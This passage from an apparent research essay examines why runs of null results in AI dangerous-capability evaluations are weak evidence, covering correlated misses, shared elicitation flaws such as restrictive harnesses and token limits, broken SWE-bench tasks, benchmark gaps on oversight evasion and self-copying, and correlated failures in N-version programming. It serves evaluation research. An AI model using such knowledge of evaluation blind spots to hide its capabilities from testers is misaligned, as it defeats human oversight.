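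Kish's formula gives all three sets of tests the same effective size, 2.5 for ten tests and 2.9 for a hundred. Ten nulls give a likelihood ratio of about 4 for the set that may have a flaw, 11 for the uniform set and 77 for the last set. After a hundred nulls, the ratios are still 4 for the first set, but 101 for the second and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for the third.

The correlation can still be used to calculate a worst case. For any miss rate *m* and correlation ρ, there is a possible shared flaw that produces exactly those values and limits the likelihood ratio to 1 + (1 − *m*)/(*m*ρ). An evaluator who knows only *m* and ρ therefore can't rule out a ceiling that low. With *m* = 0.55, this worst-case ceiling reaches 100 only if ρ is about 0.008 or less. Showing that ρ was that small would take a lot of data from tests in which a capable model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

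### Why a run of nulls can't reveal its own correlation

An analyst estimates ρ by dividing the variance between groups by the total variance. If every result is null, both variances are zero, so the estimate is undefined. Adding more nulls or regrouping them doesn't change this.

Fitting a statistical model doesn't solve this problem. If the success rate is zero, an all-null record is certain whatever the value of ρ, so the best fit is equally good for every correlation. The analyst could instead fix the success rate at 45%, as in the opening example. Ten nulls would then have a probability of 0.0025 if ρ = 0 and 0.55 if ρ = 1, so the record would favour perfect correlation by a factor of 217. At any fixed success rate above zero, an all-null record always fits a high correlation better than independence.

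If the model lacks the capability, ten nulls have probability 1, so that explanation fits the record even better. A run of nulls therefore cannot show whether any of them were misses, let alone how strongly a capable model's misses are correlated.

Zhang and Martinez could estimate ρ because their judges accepted some answers and rejected others. Even so, they prove that without human labels, four ratings per item are not generally enough to recover the correlation and error rates. Five are enough for almost all parameter values. At ρ = 1, no number is enough, because all the ratings of an item coincide and provide only one observation.

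This limits a proposal in Kaur's paper. Her reporting template for red-team nulls has an entry for ρ, to be "Estimated from the run, or an upper bound". Estimating ρ from the run can work when some of the outputs are harmful. In one of Kaur's examples, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, and one of the four did so in about half the samples. The model card didn't report the full counts, but with them an analyst could estimate how strongly responses to the same prompt resemble each other. When no responses are harmful, the run can't provide an estimate, so the entry has to be an upper bound from another source.

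Even a record with some successes would not solve the whole problem. An estimate that compares prompt templates measures how much more alike results are within a template than across templates. If all the templates run through one harness, it affects them equally, so the comparison does not show its effect. An evaluator could then find a correlation near zero between prompts even though one setting was lowering the success rate on all of them. Detecting that would require results from several harnesses.

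Partial-credit scores, such as the number of attack steps each attempt completed, can vary even when no attempt passes, so an evaluator might use them to calculate ρ. But the result can be lower or higher than the correlation between pass-or-fail results. Noonan gives an example from a test of a question-answering model, in which scores for questions about the same paragraph had an estimated correlation of about −0.003. After Noonan reduced the scores to whether they were above or below the 90th percentile, the estimate was 0.064. In contrast, when normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between above-or-below results is 0.32 at the 90th percentile and 0.18 at the 99th.

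When every result is null, every score is below the passing mark, so the analyst would have to extrapolate to a part of the scale with no data. The scores may also come from a model that lacks the capability, and its early steps may not succeed or fail together in the same way that a capable model's final steps would.

Kaur also warns against putting an effective size into a binomial confidence interval. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is for a whole number of independent trials, but an effective size is usually not a whole number and is based on an approximate variance. She recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual number of trials alongside one from a method that models the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial model that Zhang and Martinez used.

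Kaur calculates that 520 clean answers, if independent, give a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. If the prompts instead form 52 groups of ten with ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 274. Using that size in the binomial formula gives a bound of 1.09%, while the beta-binomial model gives 0.82%. With ρ = 0.5, the bounds are 3.1% and 2.0% respectively. As ρ approaches 1, both approach 5.6%, the bound for 52 independent trials.

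The better method corrects the arithmetic but still requires a value for ρ, and the 520 clean answers are compatible with every value in that range. The calculation also assumes that the 52 groups are independent. If all 520 prompts depended on one component that made them succeed or fail together, they would count as a single trial, and the upper bound on the harm rate would be 95%.

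## Failures that share an elicitation method

The results in a suite often all depend on the same elicitation method, because evaluators usually choose one and use it for every task. A poor choice of prompt, harness, tools, number of attempts or budget can then make a model fail every task, however many there are. In some documented cases, researchers changed the method but kept the same tasks, and most of the failures became successes.

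### Faults that one fix would remove

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, sorts failures in its elicitation guidelines by how easily an evaluator could fix them. A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability. For example, the harness may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. A bug fix or a little training removes the problem, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on some tasks would hurt on others.

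Spurious failures are the most serious problem with counting null results as evidence. If fixing one fault in the elicitation method would improve results on nearly every task, that fault affected nearly all of them, so the failures are not independent evidence.

METR advises evaluators to fix spurious failures and rerun the task, or else count the run as a success. It also suggests that the elicitation may be at fault if a model does badly even on relatively easy tasks. Evaluators can't check for this with a suite of only hard tasks. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses, since it had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups or respond to fixes as expected.

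### CyberSecEval 2 and Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of security tests that Meta released in April 2024. Part of the suite measured whether language models could exploit flaws planted in small programs. Software generated many of these tests at random, so models could not have memorised them, and produced a working solution for each, so every one was solvable. Bhatt and colleagues gave all the models the same tests, queried each model several times and averaged the scores. Most models scored 0 in the buffer-overflow category, and none did very well overall. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

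Meta's precautions dealt with bad tasks and bad luck, but not with the prompt. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, pointed out that the prompt gave the model a whole source file and required an answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning. The model also could not try something, see the result and correct it. Even if Meta's software had generated ten thousand more tests, the same restrictions would have applied to all of them.

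Glazunov and Brand ran two categories of the tests with Naptime, their own harness. It let a model reason at length, look through the code, run scripts, use a debugger and have its answer checked automatically, over up to 16 steps. On the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo's average score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 0.71 with one attempt per test and 1.00 with ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Meta had not tested, scored 0.01 with the original prompt and 0.96 in Naptime, with ten attempts per test in both cases.

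Glazunov and Brand also checked whether repetition alone would have been enough. Twenty attempts per test under the original prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, entirely from partial solutions worth half marks. On a pass-or-fail standard, every result would have been null, even though the same model passed every test with a better harness. They expected the score under the original prompt to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they made. For full solutions, this is about as close as real data come to a case where a flaw shared by every attempt makes the detection rate zero.

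The result for the other category, advanced memory corruption, is less clear. The best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand had also improved how the tests detected success, and they found that some tests had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed, the improved detection in place and twenty attempts under each method, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with the original prompt and 0.55 in Naptime. The harness still raised the score, but by 0.23 rather than the headline 0.52.

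Both publications report average scores, and Meta's results section omits the number of tests in each category, so the number of reversed nulls is unknown. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact on security researchers' daily work, and they didn't claim that the models were dangerous. Meta's practical conclusion may therefore have been right for its time, even though the nulls behind it were poor evidence.

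### Successive results on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level. In each one, the model has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists the successive results. The team that built the benchmark reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 puzzles. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0. A team using a specialised harness called EnIGMA reached 72 of 100 that September, and in December Turtayev and colleagues, at Palisade Research, reached 81 of 85 with a simpler design.

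The teams in this sequence used different models and left out different puzzles, so comparing their results is not a fair measure of how much elicitation matters. The Palisade team's own runs allow a fairer comparison. Under a design close to the original, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles with one attempt each and 43 with ten. The team then gave it more software tools, a fuller record of its own actions, more turns and a fixed format for its commands, and had it write out a thought before each action, a design known as ReAct. GPT-4o then solved 78 puzzles with only five attempts each. It therefore solved at least 35 of the 42 puzzles that it had failed ten times under the earlier design.

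One fault in the original design was its limit of ten turns per puzzle. Agents (models working in a harness) often found the flag but had no turn left to submit it, so these runs counted as failures.

Several fixes contributed to the gain. Turtayev and colleagues credited ReAct with the largest improvement, but removing other improvements one at a time from their best design also lowered the number of solved puzzles, by between two and eight each time. Removing the fixed command format caused the largest of these losses.

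Some of the successes may also have come from memory. Turtayev and colleagues suspected that the training data included parts of the benchmark, so they asked an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles. It got nine right, though seven of those appeared easy. Memorisation alone can't readily explain the improvement, because GPT-4o had the same training under both designs.

The original InterCode design was less damaging than Meta's prompt, since GPT-4o still solved half the puzzles with enough attempts. Its effect was closer to the low but unknown detection rate described earlier than to a complete flaw. Changing the method improved results more than adding attempts did.

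### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

Harnesses still make a large difference to the strongest models' scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from 3 September 2026 for a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. A model must work out each game's rules and goal without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently it uses its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

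The Standard harness treats models from every company alike. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results, on the same semi-private set of games, are:

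| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both scores, including the 62.7%, show that Astra could play these games, so this is a case of sensitivity to the harness and not a reversed null. It still shows that varying the wrong thing gives little protection against underestimating a model. All six levels of effort in the Standard harness scored at least 34 points below the lowest score in the Provider Adapter harness, even though six different scores look like a thorough search. The Provider Adapter run was also cheaper at every level of effort.

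An earlier experiment with a weaker model comes closer to a reversal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's examination of low scores by GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

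OpenAI ran this comparison itself and stood to benefit from a good result. But François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the settings as legitimate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objected to harnesses built for one benchmark, but not to general settings available to every customer, as long as the report states the settings and the cost.

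Reading the logs of failed runs would not necessarily have exposed the problem. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had used AI coding tools to compare two other models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each game and identify how the models failed. OpenAI's staff saw similar confusion in Sol's logs, which at first looked like a weakness of the model. They traced much of it to the harness only when they asked what the model could still remember at each move.

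The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions. But an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs to know what a model can do under the best method a user might reasonably try, and any developer could use both of OpenAI's settings. Mixing the two kinds of score also causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses.

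### Computing budget as a shared limit

Evaluators also commonly set one limit on how long a model may work on each task, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on a suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily as they raised this limit. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks required up to 50 million. On software-engineering benchmarks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* also reports a gain of around 22% on difficult academic questions with limits up to 5 million tokens.

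A shared token limit has little effect on short tasks, but every task that requires more tokens than the limit allows fails for the same reason. The model then succeeds on easier tasks and fails on harder ones, which is also what an evaluator would expect if the model had reached the limit of its ability.

A limit can also become too low without anyone changing it. In similar tests, AISI and Irregular found that newer models kept improving at budgets where older models gained much less. An evaluator could reasonably set a limit where last year's models stopped improving, then miss much of what this year's models can do by reusing it. When AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, the model's performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

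Low token limits don't always hide much capability. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to measure trends on its narrow cybersecurity tasks, but still found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in the suite. Whether the limit matters depends on both the model and the task, so an evaluator has to raise it and check whether the results change. If they stay the same across a tenfold increase, the limit is less likely to explain the remaining failures.

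### Cases in which better elicitation changed little

People may remember these examples because the results were striking. A team that tripled a score would publish the result, while a team that spent a month improving its prompts and gained nothing might not. The examples therefore can't show how often a poor method hides a capability.

METR has published two studies that each report improvements that had little effect. In the first, METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including coding, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded 5% of the time in a simple harness. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time in the same harness. METR then added better tools and prompts, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight actions at each step.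 The success rate rose only to 38%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

METR's further work added little to the large improvement from OpenAI's training. METR took this as tentative evidence that making a model dramatically more capable isn't easy once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's restricted service. Success had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, so a larger budget would probably not have helped these agents. Two public harnesses METR tried performed noticeably worse than its own simple one, which suggests that an evaluator can easily lower a model's performance by accident.

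The later study is a better test of the objection because it compared harnesses that skilled teams had built. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examined whether the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models would raise METR's time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Neither company's harness outperformed METR's defaults.

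Turtayev and colleagues tried a more elaborate search method on the remaining unsolved puzzles, and it did no better than their existing design. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, found that success at attacking rose steadily with spending, while on defensive tasks the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. Elicitation can also help on one task and not on another. Noqta (2026) reports, second-hand, that when ARC Prize tested a harness tuned to particular public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

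Some of these disappointing results are nulls and may have a shared cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on the buffer-overflow tests, scoring 0.19 with twenty attempts under the original prompt and 0.21 in the new harness. The model may lack the skill, or the prompt may not have made the goal clear enough. Gemini 1.5 Flash also scored only 0.26 in Naptime until Glazunov and Brand added one sentence that stated the goal explicitly. Its score then rose to 0.72. They expected the same sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo but reported no result for it.

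In most of these cases, researchers got large gains from removing an obstacle, such as a ban on reasoning, a missing memory or too few turns, and small gains from refining a method that already worked fairly well. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on a handful of cases and on hindsight about which methods counted as obstructed. It suggests that evaluators can lower *s*, the probability of a shared flaw, by showing that a competent rival harness gives no better results, as METR did.

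The objection is correct that the cases don't supply a value for *s*, but the flaw can matter even if it is rare. If only one suite in twenty had an elicitation method that disabled it completely, the likelihood ratio from a suite's nulls could never exceed 20, and someone who started from even odds would still give the model nearly a 5% chance of having the capability.

### How seldom papers report their methods

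A better estimate of *s* would require many published evaluations that describe their elicitation in enough detail to compare. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined how often academic papers provide that detail. They preregistered their analysis plan and searched a database of academic publications, collecting 112,303 records dated January 2022 to April 2026. A classifier selected 18,574 that evaluated language models. The audit covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

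Only 21.2% of full-text papers and 2.2% of abstracts on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether that mode was on. Only 18.4% of full-text papers stated when the evaluation took place, which matters because companies often update a model without changing its name. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best one available at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and used a model with a score on the index, the median was only 3.52 points. We can therefore be more confident that the tested models were behind than about how far behind they were.

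Old models and weak settings can also reinforce each other. In one illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine handicaps that each preserve 90% of a model's performance together leave 39% of it. This calculation assumes the handicaps are independent, but Gringras and Salahshoor caution that in practice they interact and can partly compensate for one another.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations, so their audit can't show how many conclusions were wrong. A paper that omits its settings may still have used good ones, and most of this literature isn't about dangerous capabilities. But anyone combining ten published failures has to know whether they came from the same elicitation method. At the disclosure rate in the audit, about eight of ten papers on reasoning models would not report whether the model's reasoning was switched on.

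## Failures that share tasks or evaluators

A better harness can't help a model pass a task whose scoring program rejects correct answers. Every model that attempts the task fails, and every team that reuses the task records another null. Writing new tasks helps only if their authors avoid the same mistakes, and people often make the same mistakes independently.

### Tasks that reject correct answers

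SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. In each one, a model reads a description of a fault in a real open-source Python project and changes the code to fix it. The model succeeds only if the changed code passes every hidden test. OpenAI tracks this kind of skill as part of its Preparedness Framework, which guides its decisions about dangerous capabilities.

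Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

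In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The developers of one mathematics library had fixed three faults in a single change, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous flaws.

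The 59.4% is the share of flawed problems among the 138 that a strong model often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applies it to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the 500, and didn't cover the other 362. The higher figure is more relevant for interpreting nulls because models tend to solve the sound problems and leave the flawed ones, so a problem that a strong model keeps failing is much more likely to be flawed than one picked at random.

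Before releasing the benchmark, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove these faults, but at least 82 flawed problems still got through. The later reviewers had an advantage because they knew which problems a strong model had failed to solve.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1%.

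This is OpenAI's own estimate, and OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. In its coverage of the earlier audit, The Decoder pointed out that leaked answers can make a company's rivals look better than they are. But both audits included human reviewers and gave specific reasons for rejecting tasks, and anyone can check the published examples.

A broken task doesn't always produce a false null. Some SWE-bench Pro tests are so lax that an incomplete fix passes. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 27.4% are broken, those models must pass more than a quarter of the broken ones. Models can also pass a broken task by remembering its fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular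 AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

When a flaw blocks correct answers, more attempts at the same task add almost no evidence. Suppose 30% of tasks reject every correct answer, and a capable model solves each sound task half the time. Ten attempts at one task all fail with probability 0.301, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3. Single attempts at ten different tasks all fail with probability 0.013, which gives a ratio of 74, provided that the flaws occur independently.

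A second team's null result is not fully independent of the first if both teams use the same tasks, even if each has its own harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tracks models on the same 731 public tasks with a uniform harness. If CAIS and a developer both find that a model fails a particular task, a harness fault becomes less likely, but the probability that the task itself is faulty barely changes.

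The ratio of 74 would also be too high for ten tasks that one team built in one way. Both SWE-bench sets take their tests from real software projects, where developers wrote the tests to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. That common origin explains why so many of the tasks have similar flaws. Models pass most of the tasks, so it clearly didn't ruin all of them. In a small suite for a dangerous capability, where every result is a null, the same kind of mistake could affect every task, and there would be no successes to rule that out.

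### Capabilities that no task covers

Even when each task is sound, a set of tests can have a shared blind spot, a region of tasks or methods that none of the tests reaches. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in six widely used or prominent benchmarks, which contain 194,955 questions on general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. They compared the questions with the capabilities and tendencies that the European Union's code of practice lists for assessing the most serious risks from general-purpose AI.

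None of the questions in the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Only five were about autonomy, 17 were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 were about offensive hacking. A developer could run all six benchmarks and learn nothing about whether a model can copy itself, whatever it scored.

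A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions, so some are probably in the wrong category. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had also labelled, its agreement with them on capabilities was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a good deal of sorting error, which seems reasonable for gaps this large.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limit. Prandi and colleagues started with the benchmarks that five large developers publicly reported, excluded tests of pure coding or mathematical accuracy, and added one newer benchmark. They left out specialised and often confidential evaluations, including those by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. The zeros therefore apply only to six general benchmarks, and other tests for these capabilities exist.

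The same problem can occur within a specialised suite. Ten hacking tasks may all start with a known weakness in a single program, while the dangerous skill is finding a route through a large network. If an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a capable model's skill lies wholly outside the suite's coverage, that 10% belongs in *s*, the probability of a shared flaw. The suite's nulls then can't give a likelihood ratio above 10, even if the tasks are flawless.

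### Repeating a trial that few people complete

Tasks can also be so hard that a test is unlikely to detect help from an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes the laboratory trial mentioned at the start. The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience to work with or without AI models on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They registered the analysis in advance and had independent judges decide who had succeeded.

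Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Suppose AI doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. By a standard approximation, a trial of this size would fail to find a statistically significant difference about 72% of the time, a higher miss rate than in the opening example. It would miss a 40% relative increase more than 90% of the time.

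A post hoc analysis estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial's results are therefore compatible with AI modestly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

Repeating the trial would narrow that interval, but only if researchers pool the data instead of counting the nulls. Suppose three more trials of the same size each gave the same estimate and interval, so that each was a null on its own. If the four results were independent, pooling them would give an interval from just above 1 to about 1.9. Someone who counted four nulls would become more confident that AI doesn't help, even though the combined data would favour the conclusion that it does.

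Pooling would not correct a design fault shared by all four trials. Most participants in both groups failed to complete the sequence. If they lacked something that written advice can't supply, such as hands-on practice or enough time at the bench, repeating the trial would produce more low completion rates in both groups. Whether that is evidence of safety depends on which users we are worried about. A real novice with the same limits would probably fail too, but someone with more practice or time might get past what stopped the participants and then benefit from the model. We would learn more from testing such people than from running a fifth identical trial.

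### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Separate teams may make the same mistakes even when each writes its own tasks. Software engineers hoped to avoid shared mistakes with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong, even if each program has some faults.

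Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They asked students to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the written requirements that an earlier experiment had exposed. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They produced 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that this testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

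Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on less than 1% of inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. The test statistic, *z*, was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

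The gap is far wider for larger groups of programs. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect three or more to fail together on less than one of the million inputs. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Teams working at different universities still produced programs with common faults. In Knight and Leveson's first analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that caused a particular Virginia program to fail, even though the Irvine program failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs overall.

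Some of the programmers had misunderstood the mathematics in the same way. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not think the written requirements had caused any of these shared faults.

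Using programs from several teams reduced failures a great deal, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. Based on the published counts, when one program failed on an input, another chosen at random also failed on it about 1.8% of the time. That is 26 times its usual failure rate, but the second program was still right in over 98% of those cases. Majority votes among three programs failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, compared with 70 in 100,000 for a single program. If failures had been independent, majority votes would have failed on about one input in a million.

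### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that Knight and Leveson had used students, a small problem and a casual development process. They thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and the six-page specification left too little room for different solutions. A rigorous process, they argued, would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. Their own study of flight-control software at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had found very few identical faults.

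Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that the critics' experiments had also used students and small programs, and that the failure rates published from those experiments were much higher than their own. They also argued that a short specification gave programmers more freedom because it left out how to solve the problem, whereas the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms.

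They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure. A majority vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and in their own data, seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of two programs often made both fail on the same input. They found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA study had tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included Kelly did test this, on 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence.

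The reply is convincing on whether failures were independent, but it can't show how dependent they would be under a different process. Knight and Leveson said that their conclusion was conditional on the one problem they had used. They accepted that their procedures would not have been enough for life-critical software and that professional programmers might have produced different results, but they saw no reason to expect fewer coincident failures from professionals. The participant with the most real-time systems experience had written a program that shared several faults with others.

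### Cases that are harder for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee published a model in 1985 that explains how programs can fail together even when their authors have no influence on each other. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) sets out its derivation. The model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs a team might have written. For each input *x*, the difficulty θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on *x*.

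If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on a given input with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is what the product rule gives. Because the variance can't be negative, the product rule is correct when every input is equally difficult and too low otherwise.

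For evaluations, the inputs are the cases that teams test, such as particular capabilities in particular models, and a failure is a miss. Suppose a method misses with probability 0.1 on half of the cases and 0.9 on the other half. Its average miss rate is 0.5, so the product rule predicts that two independent uses of the method both miss with probability 0.25. The correct probability is 0.41, the average of 0.01 for the first half and 0.81 for the second. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of the miss rate across cases.

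The first miss is evidence that the case is hard. It raises the probability of a hard case from 0.5 to 0.9, so the next test misses with probability 0.82. Ten tests on the same case all miss with probability 0.17, compared with about 0.001 under the product rule, so the likelihood ratio is about 6 instead of 1,024. The math is the same as for an unknown detection rate, but here the misses are correlated because the case itself is hard for every team, even if the teams share no prompt, tool or opinion.

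The effect can be larger still when misses are rare. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails on about 0.58% of inputs, and by the product rule two programs would fail together on about 0.0034%. The actual figure is 0.37% because the failures are concentrated on a few difficult inputs, so when the first program fails, the second has a 64% chance of failing too.

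Some capabilities are plausibly hard for any evaluator to detect, such as a skill that may appear only after tens of millions of tokens of work. Most teams that run shorter evaluations will miss it, however carefully they write their tasks. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams draw from the same population of methods. Littlewood and Miller later extended their model to teams that deliberately work in different ways.

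### What AI evaluators have in common

AI evaluators often use the same materials. All five developers whose reports Prandi and colleagues examined used MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and OpenAI and Anthropic both used a biology test under the name SecureBio. Evaluators can also share software. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that the UK's institute made its testing framework, Inspect, freely available. This saves other teams a lot of work, but a bug in the framework could affect every team that uses it. We can't tell how many teams rely on Inspect from its availability alone, however, and heavy use also makes it more likely that somebody finds the bug.

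Outside evaluation teams also share limits on access. In its review of earlier research, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers decide who may test their models and in what form. If five outside teams can only send prompts and read the answers, all five will miss a capability that would appear only after fine-tuning. Shared training or contractors could also give evaluators similar habits, though both are less documented publicly.

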